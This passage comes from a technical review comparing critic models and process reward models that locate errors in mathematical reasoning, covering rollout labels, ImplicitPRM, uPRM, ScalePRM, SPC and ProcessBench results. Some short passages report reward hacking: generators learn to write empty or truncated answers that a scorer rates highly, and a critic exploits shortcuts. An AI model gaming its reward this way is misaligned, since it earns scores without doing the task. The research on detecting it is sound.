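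CTRL learned from Qwen's programs, but on CodeContests it also helped GPT-4o, which solved well over twice as many problems as Qwen when both worked unaided. On LiveCodeBench, CTRL raised GPT-4o's score from 32.3% to 33.4%, while the untrained Qwen critic raised it to 35.4%. On simpler programming problems, CTRL had almost no effect. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results are weak evidence of how CTRL would do with current ones.

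Xie and colleagues also state that critics less capable than their generators usually lower performance, but their evidence is thin. They gave untrained critics of different sizes access to test results, and in three pairings the critic was smaller than its generator. The number of problems solved fell by 9% in one pairing, stayed the same in another and rose by 30% in the third. Each generator solved so few problems unaided that a difference of one or two problems would explain much of the variation.

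In Critique-RL, a 7B critic raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 79.1% to 80.3% on MATH500 and from 21.4% to 23.5% on TheoremQA. On MATH500, 89.2% of the critic's verdicts were correct, compared with 79.1% if it had approved every answer. On TheoremQA, only 46.6% were correct, compared with 78.6% if it had rejected every answer. The critic could therefore judge the larger model on the kind of mathematics it had trained on, but it approved most of the wrong answers on TheoremQA.

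RefCritic used its 14B critic to filter solutions from stronger generators, without asking them to revise. The critic removed solutions it judged wrong, and the final answer was the most common one among the rest. With 32 solutions per problem, this raised QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 1.5 points over voting on all the solutions. Filtering is easier than helping a model revise because the right answer only has to be among the samples already. StepWiser's gains in guided search were also small compared with its gains in locating errors.

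A fixed critic may also become less useful as the model it supervises improves. Bao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B model in three rounds and had the version from each round critique solutions from all three. The first version scored 25.1 when critiquing its own solutions but 19.6 on those from the third round. The later versions did better on the previous round's solutions than on their own.

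*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports a failure that looks like direct evidence against small critics. Wang trained a generator to write reasoning in the style of Qwen models, and a smaller critic to distinguish the generator's text from real Qwen reasoning. Within a few hundred updates, the critic had learned shortcuts. It scored well on new examples but gave the generator nothing useful to learn from. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator.

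This critic judged whether reasoning was authentic, not whether it was correct. Superficial stylistic habits can reveal who wrote a text, but they are a much poorer guide to whether a calculation is right. Checking a calculation can also be easier than producing it, whereas a small model has no such advantage in recognising a larger model's style. Wang's result therefore leaves open whether a small critic can find a stronger generator's mistakes. It does show that a critic can pass a test on new examples by using cues that are useless for training, and critics of mathematics face the same risk.

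## Using a bare score or an untrained general model instead

Training a model to write critiques takes labels, example critiques or long periods of sampling. Two simpler tools might make that effort unnecessary. A scalar step scorer is fast because it reads a solution once and generates no text. A general reasoning model can write critiques when prompted, without being trained as a critic, and such models improve with every release.

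### How a scalar step scorer works

The scorer that Zheng and colleagues trained to accompany ProcessBench is typical. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that classifies steps as correct or incorrect. At the line break after each step, the model outputs a probability p that the step is correct. Training on PRM800K minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one step is:

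- −log p if the step's label is "correct"
- −log(1 − p) if the step's label is "incorrect"

If the scorer gives a step a 0.9 probability of being correct, the loss is about 0.11 when the step is correct and 2.30 when it is wrong, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

The first step that scores below a chosen threshold is marked as the first error. If four steps score 0.97, 0.91, 0.34 and 0.62, a threshold of 0.5 marks step 3, but at 0.3 no step is marked as an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) fixes the threshold at 0.5. For the Skywork scorers, which give graded scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and kept it for the other parts. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on GSM8K but about 22 on the two olympiad-level sets. Fitting the threshold to easy problems may explain some of that drop.

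*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses all the probabilities together. The probability that the first error is at step j is the product of p over the earlier steps, times 1 − p for step j. In the example, the probability is 0.97 × 0.91 × 0.66, or about 58%, for step 3 and 19% for no error. The two methods can disagree when a scorer gives every step a middling probability. If three steps each get 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 accepts them all, but the chance that all three are correct is only 22%, and the first error is most likely at step 1 (40%).

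The best scorers locate errors well. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averages 73.5 on ProcessBench, above DeepCritic and StepWiser and close to the 75.2 of GenPRM's 7B critic. Graded scores also suit search, where a program must rank several possible next steps. The scorer can store its computation for the earlier steps and process only the new one, whereas a critic has to write a new critique each time.

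### Step scores from outcome labels

Scorers usually need step labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, introduced a way to avoid them, now known as ImplicitPRM. It uses two copies of a language model, one that they train and one reference copy that stays fixed. The score of a solution y is:

r(y) = β × log [π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability the trained copy gives to the whole text, π_ref(y) is the reference copy's probability, and β is a constant set to 0.05. Training raises r for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. One version applies the cross-entropy loss to each solution separately. Another, based on a method called DPO, compares right and wrong solutions in pairs.

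The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the solution's score divides into step scores:

score of step t = β × sum over the tokens in step t of log [π(token) ÷ π_ref(token)]

Each token's probability depends on all the text before it. If the trained copy assigns a step twice the probability that the reference does, the step scores 0.05 × log 2, or about +0.035. If it assigns a tenth of the reference's probability, the step scores about −0.115.

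Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total up to step t, which they call q, has a second meaning:

q = β × log E[exp(r(y) ÷ β)]

E averages over all the ways the reference copy might complete the solution from that point. The total therefore lies between the mean score of those completions and the highest score among them. Rollout labels estimate similar quantities by sampling, and ImplicitPRM gets them without rollouts.

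However, r is the score the model has learned, which may not match whether the answer is correct. The equation holds for any pair of language models, even before training, so it cannot show that a low step score indicates an error. If the trained copy has learned to favour solutions for a superficial reason, its step scores will have the same fault.

Yuan and colleagues trained their scorers on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. Their version of Math-Shepherd, a scorer trained on rollout labels, needed 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version of ImplicitPRM. When they used each scorer to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH500 problems, the DPO version of ImplicitPRM averaged 50.4% accuracy, the cross-entropy version 48.4% and Math-Shepherd 47.8%. The cross-entropy version beat majority voting only when they used its scores to weight the votes.

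ImplicitPRM is much weaker at locating errors. Fan and colleagues trained one from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 3,200 solutions they used for TIPS, and it scored 26.7 on ProcessBench. With 197,000 solutions, it scored 41.5. The same model scored 63.8 untrained when it could write out its reasoning, and 77.7 after TIPS. *FreePRM* (2025) uses outcome labels more directly. It marks every step correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if the answer is wrong, and adds a third "buffer" option that lets the scorer discount doubtful labels.

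Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), starts from an ordinary reward model, which learns from pairs of responses and is trained only on its score for the complete text. Its scores partway through are close to noise. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the training loss:

- **Lookahead**: the squared difference between the score after each token and the final score, with a weight of 0.01.
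- **Smoothness**: the squared difference between the scores after neighbouring tokens, with a weight of 0.1.

Both penalties hold the later score fixed, so training moves earlier scores towards later ones. The lookahead penalty is smallest when each score equals the final score expected from the text so far. In one example, x + y = 3 and x is 1 greater than y. A faulty solution goes from 2y = 2 to y = 2 in its third step. The score stays level through the two correct steps and drops sharply at the third.

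TCRM averages 44.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 43.2 for the best ImplicitPRM trained on the same mathematical data. Most of the gain is on OlympiadBench, and TCRM is 3.2 points behind ImplicitPRM on GSM8K. A version of TCRM trained on general preferences scored 23.7. Nikulkov points out that TCRM's score predicts how a response will turn out, not how good it is so far. A mistake that generators usually correct later might therefore hardly lower the score.

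### Scores without any labels

Gadetsky and colleagues train a scorer, uPRM, without step labels or final answers. They use the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model, already gives to the symbols "+" and "−" after a step. For example, to test whether step 3 is the first error, they write "+" after steps 1 and 2 and "−" after step 3, then add up the model's log-probabilities for those symbols. A higher total means that step 3 is a more plausible first error according to the model.

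They score about 13 solutions in one long text, so that the earlier marked solutions serve as examples for the later ones. This created a loophole, because the total could be very high when every solution had the same verdict, such as "no error", whatever the solutions contained. They added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the verdicts are "no error" or "first step". Reinforcement learning then trains the scorer to propose positions with high totals, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Once trained, the scorer judges each solution separately. Training took 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for the same scorer trained on human labels.

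uPRM averages 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for using the general model's "+" and "−" probabilities directly, one solution at a time. But the same 14B model scored 52.2 without training when Zheng and colleagues had it write critiques and took the majority verdict of eight. uPRM takes less compute to run, but its training did not make up for the lack of written reasoning.

| Scorer | Training labels | ProcessBench score |
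|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollout labels, filtered by a larger model | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollout labels, filtered by a larger model | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| uPRM, 14B | None | 48.4 |
| TCRM, 8B | Outcome labels | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, 8B | Outcome labels | 43.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Rollout labels, unfiltered | 31.5 |

The scorers that avoid step labels are thus 25 to 30 points behind the best 7B scorer. Gadetsky and colleagues argue that locating errors precisely matters less than it seems. They had ten scorers choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. All ten averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and one that scores only 26.6 on ProcessBench. A perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%. This supports using a scorer that needs no step labels, but it also shows that none of the ten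 contributed much.

A written judgement may help more with this task. In a similar test by Fan and colleagues that used a different generator, majority voting got 67.8%, the larger ImplicitPRM 68.8%, and a scorer trained on rollout labels 69.2%. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from which they trained both scorers, got 71.6% when it reasoned in writing.

A generator trained with a bare score as its reward can also learn to get high scores with bad answers. In the experiments of Gadetsky and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B learned within about 30 updates to write empty or meaningless answers that the scorer trained on human labels rated highly. When uPRM provided the scores, the failure came after about 100 updates, when the generator began to write one sensible step and stop. Two other generators finished training on uPRM's scores without such a failure, and the smaller one ended up about four points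 more accurate than when it was rewarded for right answers.

### Prompting a general model

Zheng and colleagues gave general models a solution in numbered paragraphs and asked them for the number of the first paragraph with an error. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, averaged 87.9 with one critique per solution, which is 2.7 points above the best critic trained with TIPS.

Fan and colleagues' table is poor evidence that general models have become worse critics, even though it lists the newer GPT-5.4-Instruct at 79.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.3, both below o1-mini. Their four figures for o1-mini are identical to the ones Zheng and colleagues published in December 2024, so they evidently copied them and ran only the newer models themselves. They do not say how much reasoning they allowed those models, and "Instruct" usually means a version that answers without long reasoning.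 The most likely explanation for the lower scores is that o1-mini reasoned at length and the newer models did not. The untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a much smaller open model that does reason at length, scored 80.3, which fits this explanation.

Prompt wording can matter too. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro located first errors better when they judged every step and a program picked the first one they rejected. GPT-5 was the strongest model overall. The open model gpt-oss-120b roughly matched OpenAI's o3, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than o3 even with extended reasoning.

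Prompted models also work outside mathematics. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the test of tool-using agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 55.2% without extended reasoning and 59.6% with it, both well above the 49.1% of the best TIPS critic, which has only four billion parameters. Extended reasoning did not always help, since GPT-5.2-Chat did much better than its reasoning version on multi-turn conversations.

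ProcessBench scores don't seem to be available for the leading models of late 2026. Those models are probably better critics than the ones in these comparisons, which would make the case for prompting stronger than it looks from the published figures.

Even small reasoning models need little training to work as critics. In Yang and colleagues' DeepCritic experiments, an untrained 7B reasoning model averaged 63.4, close to the trained critic's 67.1. TIPS made a 4B reasoning model much better at locating errors but barely better at choosing among eight solutions, so a developer who only wants to pick good answers has little reason to train a critic.

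### What each judgement costs

Suppose a generator writes eight candidate solutions to a 100-token problem, each with ten steps and 500 tokens. A scalar scorer can score all ten steps of a solution in one pass, so it makes eight passes, reads 4,800 tokens and generates none. A critic reads the same text and also generates about 14,400 tokens. This assumes about 1,800 tokens per solution, the average length for Qwen3-4B-Instruct at the end of its TIPS training.

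The computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters in the model:

| Judge | Tokens read | Tokens written | Relative computation | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 4,800 | 0 | 1 | 73.5 |
| ImplicitPRM, 8B, with its reference copy | 9,600 | 0 | 2.3 | 43.2 |
| TIPS critic, 4B instruct | 4,800 | 14,400 | 2.3 | 77.7 |
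| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 4,800 | 0 | 10.3 | 78.3 |

So a scorer does not always need less computation than a critic. The small critic nearly matches the 72B scorer with less than a quarter of the computation. It is slower than these figures suggest, though, because a model can read a whole solution at once but has to write a critique one token at a time. A 70B general model writing critiques of the same length would need about 40 times the computation of the 7B scorer. A critic that writes separately about every step, as StepWiser does, would have to write 80 critiques instead of eight.

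With the 14,400 tokens the critic uses, a generator of the same size could write about 29 more solutions. A fair test would therefore compare the critic with majority voting over about 37 solutions, but Fan and colleagues compared it with voting over the original eight.

The amount of computation scoring takes, relative to generation, also depends on the generator. Yuan and colleagues found that an ordinary 8B scorer used about as much processor time as a 7B generator had used to write the solutions, but only 11% as much as a 70B generator. They ran the generators on faster software than the scorers, so these figures probably overstate the relative processor time scoring needs.

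### When a trained critic is still worth having

The strongest reason to train a critic is having a large number of solutions to judge. A training run with eight solutions to each of 100,000 problems would need 1.44 billion tokens of critiques. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, critiques from a commercial model would cost $14,400 for one pass over the problems, and many runs make several passes. A small critic can run on the developer's own processors. For a few hundred solutions, the price hardly matters and a strong general model is the simpler choice.

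Open weights matter when the solutions are confidential or when results have to stay comparable over time, since a company can change or withdraw a commercial model. But a developer can get the same benefits by prompting an open reasoning model. Training is worthwhile only if that model is too large to run or too inaccurate on the solutions it has to judge.

A separate critic may also avoid some of the generator's blind spots. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, among the known biases of AI feedback. *FLAWS* (2025) tests whether models can find errors that models have inserted into scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of five at finding wrong assumptions, although it had written most of those errors. It could have the same blind spot as generator and critic, or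 it could be worse at finding errors in general, and the estimate of its performance is very uncertain.

But training does not make a critic independent of the models it judges. The DeepCritic and TIPS critics started mostly from Qwen models, and Qwen models wrote many of the ProcessBench solutions they judged, so the prompted GPT and Claude models were more independent on that test. A developer who wants independence needs a critic from a different model family than the generator, and should also check who wrote the critiques it was trained on.

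## What a step label measures

Supporters of outcome labels dispute that step labels should be used as a reward, and whether they should depends partly on what they measure. Researchers call a step correct in two senses. It can be valid, meaning that it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, or promising, meaning that a model continuing from it is likely to reach the right answer. Human labellers mostly judge validity, while rollouts measure promise.

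In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the term "process reward model" only for a model that judges whether a step is valid, and call a model that predicts success a "value model". They argue that training on rollout labels produces a value model.

### A valid step that fails and a wrong step that succeeds

Suppose a problem states that x + y = 5 and xy = 3, and asks for x³ + y³. The quick method is to expand (x + y)³, which gives x³ + y³ = 125 − 45 = 80. A generator takes a longer route:

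1. x and y are the roots of t² − 5t + 3 = 0, so they are (5 + √13)/2 and (5 − √13)/2.
2. Their cubes are 40 + 12√13 and 40 − 12√13.
3. The sum of the cubes is 80.

Step 1 is valid but leads to awkward algebra, and a weak model might reach 80 from there only one time in ten. Step 2 is wrong, because the cubes are 40 + 11√13 and 40 − 11√13. The mistake cancels in the addition, so almost any model that continues from step 2 will answer 80.

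A careful person would mark step 1 correct and step 2 incorrect, but rollouts would favour step 2. A rule based on the change in success rate, like StepWiser's, would favour it even more strongly, since the rate jumps from about 10% to nearly 100%. Keeping step 2 makes sense when searching for right answers, but a critic that has to report the first wrong step should reject it.

### How rollouts produce a label

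The usual way to measure promise comes from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to evaluate a position by trying out many continuations. A model they call the completer writes N rollouts from a step, and these determine the step's label, which can be hard or soft. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. Xiong and colleagues later tested this as the any-success rule. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. With N = 8, *Math-Shepherd* labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

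If each completion succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The hard label then marks the step wrong, whether or not it is valid:

| Chance of success after the step | Marked wrong with 8 rollouts | Marked wrong with 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

If a step is marked wrong when every rollout from it fails, a valid step that leaves a 10% chance of success will be marked wrong 43% of the time with eight rollouts. Small risks also add up over a solution. If five valid steps each leave a 30% chance of success, at least one of them will be marked wrong about 26% of the time, which puts the first error in the wrong place.

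More rollouts reduce this error but let more invalid steps pass. If each rollout from an invalid step has a 10% chance of success, the step passes 57% of the time with eight rollouts and 81% with 16. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70B completer agreed with theirs on 86% of the steps with four rollouts per step, but agreement fell as the number of rollouts rose, which they attributed to wrong steps passing.

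With eight rollouts, a step is more likely to pass than fail whenever p is above about 8%. A critic that was rewarded for matching hard labels and could estimate p perfectly would therefore get the most reward by approving every step above that level and rejecting every step below it, whether or not the step is valid. With 16 rollouts, the level drops to about 4%. DeepCritic's rule, which discards ambiguous solutions, and StepWiser's relative labels set the boundary differently, but both still use the completer's success as evidence of correctness.

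### Labels that depend on the completer

A wrong step can pass because its error cancels out, or because the completer guesses the right answer or corrects the mistake. A stronger completer corrects more mistakes, so more wrong steps pass, while a weaker one fails more often after valid steps.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels with the human labels in ProcessBench and found that rollout labels sometimes placed the first error too early and sometimes too late. The study used four completers, with eight rollouts per step, and measured how often each completer solved each problem from scratch. On problems that a completer rarely solved, its labels tended to place the first error too early. Labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct placed it too late mainly on problems the model usually solved, where it could recover from a wrong step. With a Llama completer, late placements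 were spread more evenly across solve rates.

The first error was misplaced, missed or wrongly reported for 56.2% of solutions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 51.8% with the Qwen model. These rates conflict less than they seem to with the 86% agreement of Wang, Li and colleagues, because their steps came from easier problems and because locating the first error usually requires several correct labels in a row. If each label independently had an 86% chance of being right, five in a row would all be right 47% of the time.

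Label quality depends on the completer's training as well as its strength. Wang, Li and colleagues got much worse labels when they removed the test questions from the completer's training data. A rollout label therefore partly reflects the completer's familiarity with the problem, which is unrelated to whether the step is valid.

### Rollouts, a model judge and people

Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels by training the same 7B scalar step scorer on each. They labelled one set of 860,000 solutions twice, first with rollouts and then by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge every step. They also trained scorers on the Math-Shepherd data and on PRM800K. The last column gives the average accuracy over seven test sets when the scorer chose among eight solutions.

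| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench score | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, data from Wang, Li and colleagues | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their labels, and the model judge's labels raised the score by 6.4 points. Human labels did best at locating errors, despite covering less than a third as many solutions and only problems from MATH. This comparison is less clean because the solutions also differ.

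The results on hard problems fit the pattern of early errors. On Omni-MATH, the scorer trained on the new rollout labels accepted only 54.4% of sound solutions, compared with 95.4% for the judge's labels and 86.3% for human labels. On GSM8K, where a completer can usually finish a sound solution, the rollout labels gave the best score of the three.

Rollout-based labels can also miss a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer, because rollouts from that step will often succeed too. The scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the error in an average of 3.8% of such ProcessBench solutions, and the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%.

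When the scorers chose among eight solutions, the new rollout labels did better than human labels. This is consistent with the paper by Wang, Li and colleagues, which also had scorers choose among solutions and reported that its labels beat PRM800K on MATH. Predicting success helps pick right answers, while judging validity helps find errors. The differences in the last column are small, though, and simple majority voting, at 66.2%, did better than all four scorers.

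The best way to combine step scores also depends on what they measure. Zhang and colleagues found that scorers trained on rollouts chose better solutions when they used only the last step's score, while the other scorers did better with the product or the minimum. If three steps have success forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, the last forecast already reflects the earlier steps. Multiplying all three gives 0.33, which penalises the solution for earlier uncertainty that later steps resolved.

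### Keeping labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined rollouts with the model judge. They kept a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000. A scorer trained on this smaller set located errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from the judge, and the rollouts may mainly have reduced the amount of training data needed.

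Zhang and colleagues applied the filter to three million solutions, kept half, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which averages 73.5 on ProcessBench. It located the error in 53.9% of the flawed solutions with right answers. Hard and soft rollout labels performed about equally on the unfiltered data, but hard labels did clearly better after filtering. They argue that a valid step should not get a label of, say, 0.6 just because some completions fail.

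The filter takes a lot of compute because it needs eight completions per step and a 72B model to check every solution, and it then discards at least half of the results. It also can't remove mistakes that both methods make, and it probably discards many of the hard cases that would be most useful for training a critic.

### Correcting rollouts, or doing without them

Ding and colleagues instead correct rollout labels without a larger model. They keep problems that the completer solves fairly often, and treat every step as correct in solutions with right answers. They run rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers, and stop at the first step from which every completion fails. Because the true error often comes slightly earlier, they soften the labels of the two steps before that step. Each softened label is the completer's success rate after the step divided by its success rate on the whole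 problem, capped at 1.

For example, suppose the completer solves a problem 80% of the time, and its success rates after each of five steps are 75%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. The labels are 1, 1, 0.63, 0.31 and 0. Dividing by the initial success rate adjusts for problems that the completer finds hard from the start.

They used ProcessBench as a stand-in for their own unlabelled data. On it, the share of wrong labels fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with the Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with the Qwen completer. Part of the reduction probably comes from leaving out problems that the completer rarely solves. A 7B scorer scored 56.8 when trained on 101,000 solutions and 59.1 when trained on 197,000, compared with 56.5 for PRM800K. The larger set took 374.5 processor-hours to produce, or about two days on eight processors.

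The gains over PRM800K came from the easier problems. The larger-data scorer reached 80.9 on GSM8K, compared with 68.2 for PRM800K, but only 45.9 on OlympiadBench, compared with 50.7. It accepted only about half of the sound solutions in the two olympiad-level sets. In a check of 60 errors, it caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect wrong steps in solutions with right answers.

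Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, replace rollouts with a direct calculation of how much a step changes a model's expectations about the answer. They compute:

step score = change in log p(right answer) − average change in log p(wrong answer)

A step's score is the change in the log probability of the right answer when the step is added to the prompt, minus the average change for four plausible wrong answers, most of them sampled from the model itself. If a step raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 40% and halves that of each wrong answer, its score is log 4 + log 2, or about 2.08. The method still needs the right answer, but the model doesn't have to write out any solutions to score a step.

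The wrong answers are essential. Lee and colleagues tested how often a trained scorer rated a correct step above an incorrect one. It did so about 77% of the time with both the right-answer and wrong-answer terms, but only 42% of the time, worse than chance, with the right-answer term alone.

The calculation cut labelling time by 84% and the number of generated tokens by 98% compared with rollouts. A 4B scorer trained on 80,000 solutions labelled this way scored 34.6 on ProcessBench. Rollout labels on the same solutions gave 27.7, and a method based on progress between steps, which needs more computation, gave 36.6. Using rollouts for the first step and the calculation for the rest gave 36.8 and still saved 70% of the time. These scores are low, even though Lee and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test set. Like rollouts, the calculation measures promise, so step 2 in the example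 with cubes would probably score well because it makes 80 much easier to predict.

Some of these benefits extend beyond mathematics. Ding and colleagues' scorer was right 39.4% of the time when choosing among eight answers to graduate-level science questions, compared with 37.3% for majority voting. On a test of science and engineering knowledge, Lee and colleagues' scorer reached 76.3%, compared with 73.5% for one trained on rollout labels.

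### Asking about validity several times

A model judge can assess a step's validity without knowing the right answer. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) improves the labels by running the judge repeatedly. Qwen3-32B checked each of 64,000 solutions 16 times. Each step's label was the majority verdict, and for each solution the researchers picked one check that agreed with the majority on every step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 of these selected checks.

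| How the judge produced the labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 |
| One check, with the right answer supplied | 66.4 |
| Majority of 16 checks, without the right answer | 67.5 |

Rahman and colleagues explain that a judge given the correct answer tends to approve flawed steps in solutions that reach it and reject sound steps in solutions that don't. This would bring back the confusion between a step's validity and the solution's success, which a judge is supposed to avoid. However, the judge without the answer scored only 1.1 points higher, and it made 16 checks while the judge with the answer made one.

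They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the judge's verdicts. The majority of the judge's 16 checks agreed with their labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check agreed on 76%. If the judge's mistakes were independent and equally likely on every step, a majority of 16 would be right about 98% of the time. The judge must therefore repeat many of its mistakes, and more votes won't correct those, though a judge from a different model family might.

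The method uses about a million checks by a 32B model. It also works with a 14B judge, where the majority labels gave a score of 65.1, compared with 61.8 for a single check.

Better labels did not make written critiques more useful for locating errors here. The models in the table gave only verdicts, and a version that also explained its verdicts scored 65.7 with the majority labels. But it was more useful as a reward. A generator trained on its verdicts averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 44.1% using the version without explanations and 43.9% using a reward based on the right answers.

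### Planting the error

Inserting an error deliberately is another way to know where it is. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each other. One, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step to contain a subtle mistake, and the other, the critic, has to detect it. In one example, the original step correctly converts the binary number 1011001 to 1121 in base 4, and the sneaky generator changes this to 11121. The critic's reward is +1 if it catches the error and −1 if it misses it, and the sneaky generator gets the opposite.

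The sneaky generator sometimes makes a harmless change, so Chen and colleagues still use rollouts to check its changes. They keep a pair of steps only if at least 75% of completions succeed after the original and none succeed after the altered version. A drop that large is unlikely to happen by chance. If a harmless change left a 75% chance of success, even four completions would all fail only 0.4% of the time. But the rule also excludes every mistake that the completer can recover from or that cancels out, so the critic never trains on planted errors like step 2 of the example with cubes.

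The critic's average accuracy on correct and incorrect steps rose from 70.8% after fine-tuning to 77.7% after two rounds of the game. These figures come from a balanced set of single steps drawn from ProcessBench, so they aren't comparable with ProcessBench scores. The opponents also had to be well matched. When the second round used the new versions of both models, the sneaky generator won only 13.2% of the time, and the accuracy of the critic trained on that data fell to 72.0%. Pairing the new sneaky generator with the older critic avoided the decline.

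The game needs no new human labels, but its starting data relies on existing ones. The appendix to *SPC* describes 21,800 initial critiques filtered with PRM800K labels and 13,000 examples of planted errors written with GPT-4's help. The two rounds then added 6,400 and 6,800 examples for the critic, each of which required sampled solutions and repeated completions. All the tests were in mathematics.

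### Limits of human labels

Researchers use human labels to show that all of these methods work, but people don't always agree on what is valid. ProcessBench leaves out the roughly 30% of solutions on which its annotators could not agree. The error rates that Ding and colleagues report therefore apply to relatively clear cases, and nobody can say how often rollouts are wrong where experts disagree.

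The neutral mark in PRM800K also mixes the two meanings. One description of a neutral step is that it is valid but makes no progress, which is partly a judgement about promise. A labeller might well mark step 1 of the example neutral because it makes the problem harder than necessary. Wang, Li and colleagues found little difference between training a scorer with two classes and with three, so the neutral class may matter little for scorers. A critic's developers still have to decide whether a clumsy but valid step deserves an objection.

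Validity is harder to define for steps that come after the first error. Step 3 of the example adds the two numbers correctly and gives the right answer, but it relies on a false step. Zhang and colleagues removed steps after the first error from their training data to avoid confusing the scorer. Lee and colleagues counted all such steps as wrong in one of their tests, but acknowledged that this may not reflect how reasoning works. Rollouts have an advantage here because the success rate can rise again when a generator corrects itself.

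Wang, Li and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, also worry that human labels go out of date, because people labelled one model's solutions and later models make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' results make this look less serious. Their scorer trained on PRM800K, which contains solutions from a GPT-4 model, did better on the Qwen and Llama solutions in ProcessBench than scorers trained on newer rollout labels. Long reasoning by current models may be a harder test.

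### Whether better labels make a better critic

Several of these comparisons suggest that better labels help. The judge's labels beat rollout labels on the same 860,000 solutions, and majority labels beat single checks. Ding and colleagues also trained two scorers on 100,000 solutions each, filtering both sets for agreement with QwQ-32B. The scorer trained on corrected rollout labels scored 60.8, and the one trained on ordinary rollout labels scored 52.5. But in all of these experiments the models learned by imitating labels or checks, and most were scalar scorers. Better labels could have a different effect on a critic trained with reinforcement learning.

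Random labeling mistakes might do little harm to a critic rewarded for matching these labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a correct verdict still earns a reward 80% of the time, so training still favors correct verdicts, though the critic learns more slowly. Systematic mistakes are more harmful. If rollouts mark most valid steps on olympiad problems as wrong, the critic earns more by rejecting those steps, and further training makes it reject them more often.

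Researchers could test how random and patterned label errors affect critics by training identical critics on the same solutions, with 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the human labels made wrong. One series would use random errors. The other would copy the errors of real rollouts, which mark the first mistake too early on hard problems and too late on easy ones. The test would need solutions labelled by several experts, including many that reach the right answer through a wrong step.

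If scores fell steadily in both series, more accurate labels would be worth paying for. If the patterned errors alone lowered scores substantially, developers should spend less on extra rollouts and more on labels that measure validity. If scores fell little in either series, something else would be limiting the critics, and cheap labels would be good enough.

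## What accuracy scores show about a critic

Most of the evidence that one label or reward works better than another comes from scores for locating the first wrong step. Some researchers think these scores measure most of what a critic has to do, because it must check every earlier step to find the first error. Others think the scores leave out too much, because a critic can pick the right step for the wrong reason, and one that does well on short solutions by older models may fail on proofs by current models or on an agent's actions.

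### ProcessBench scores side by side

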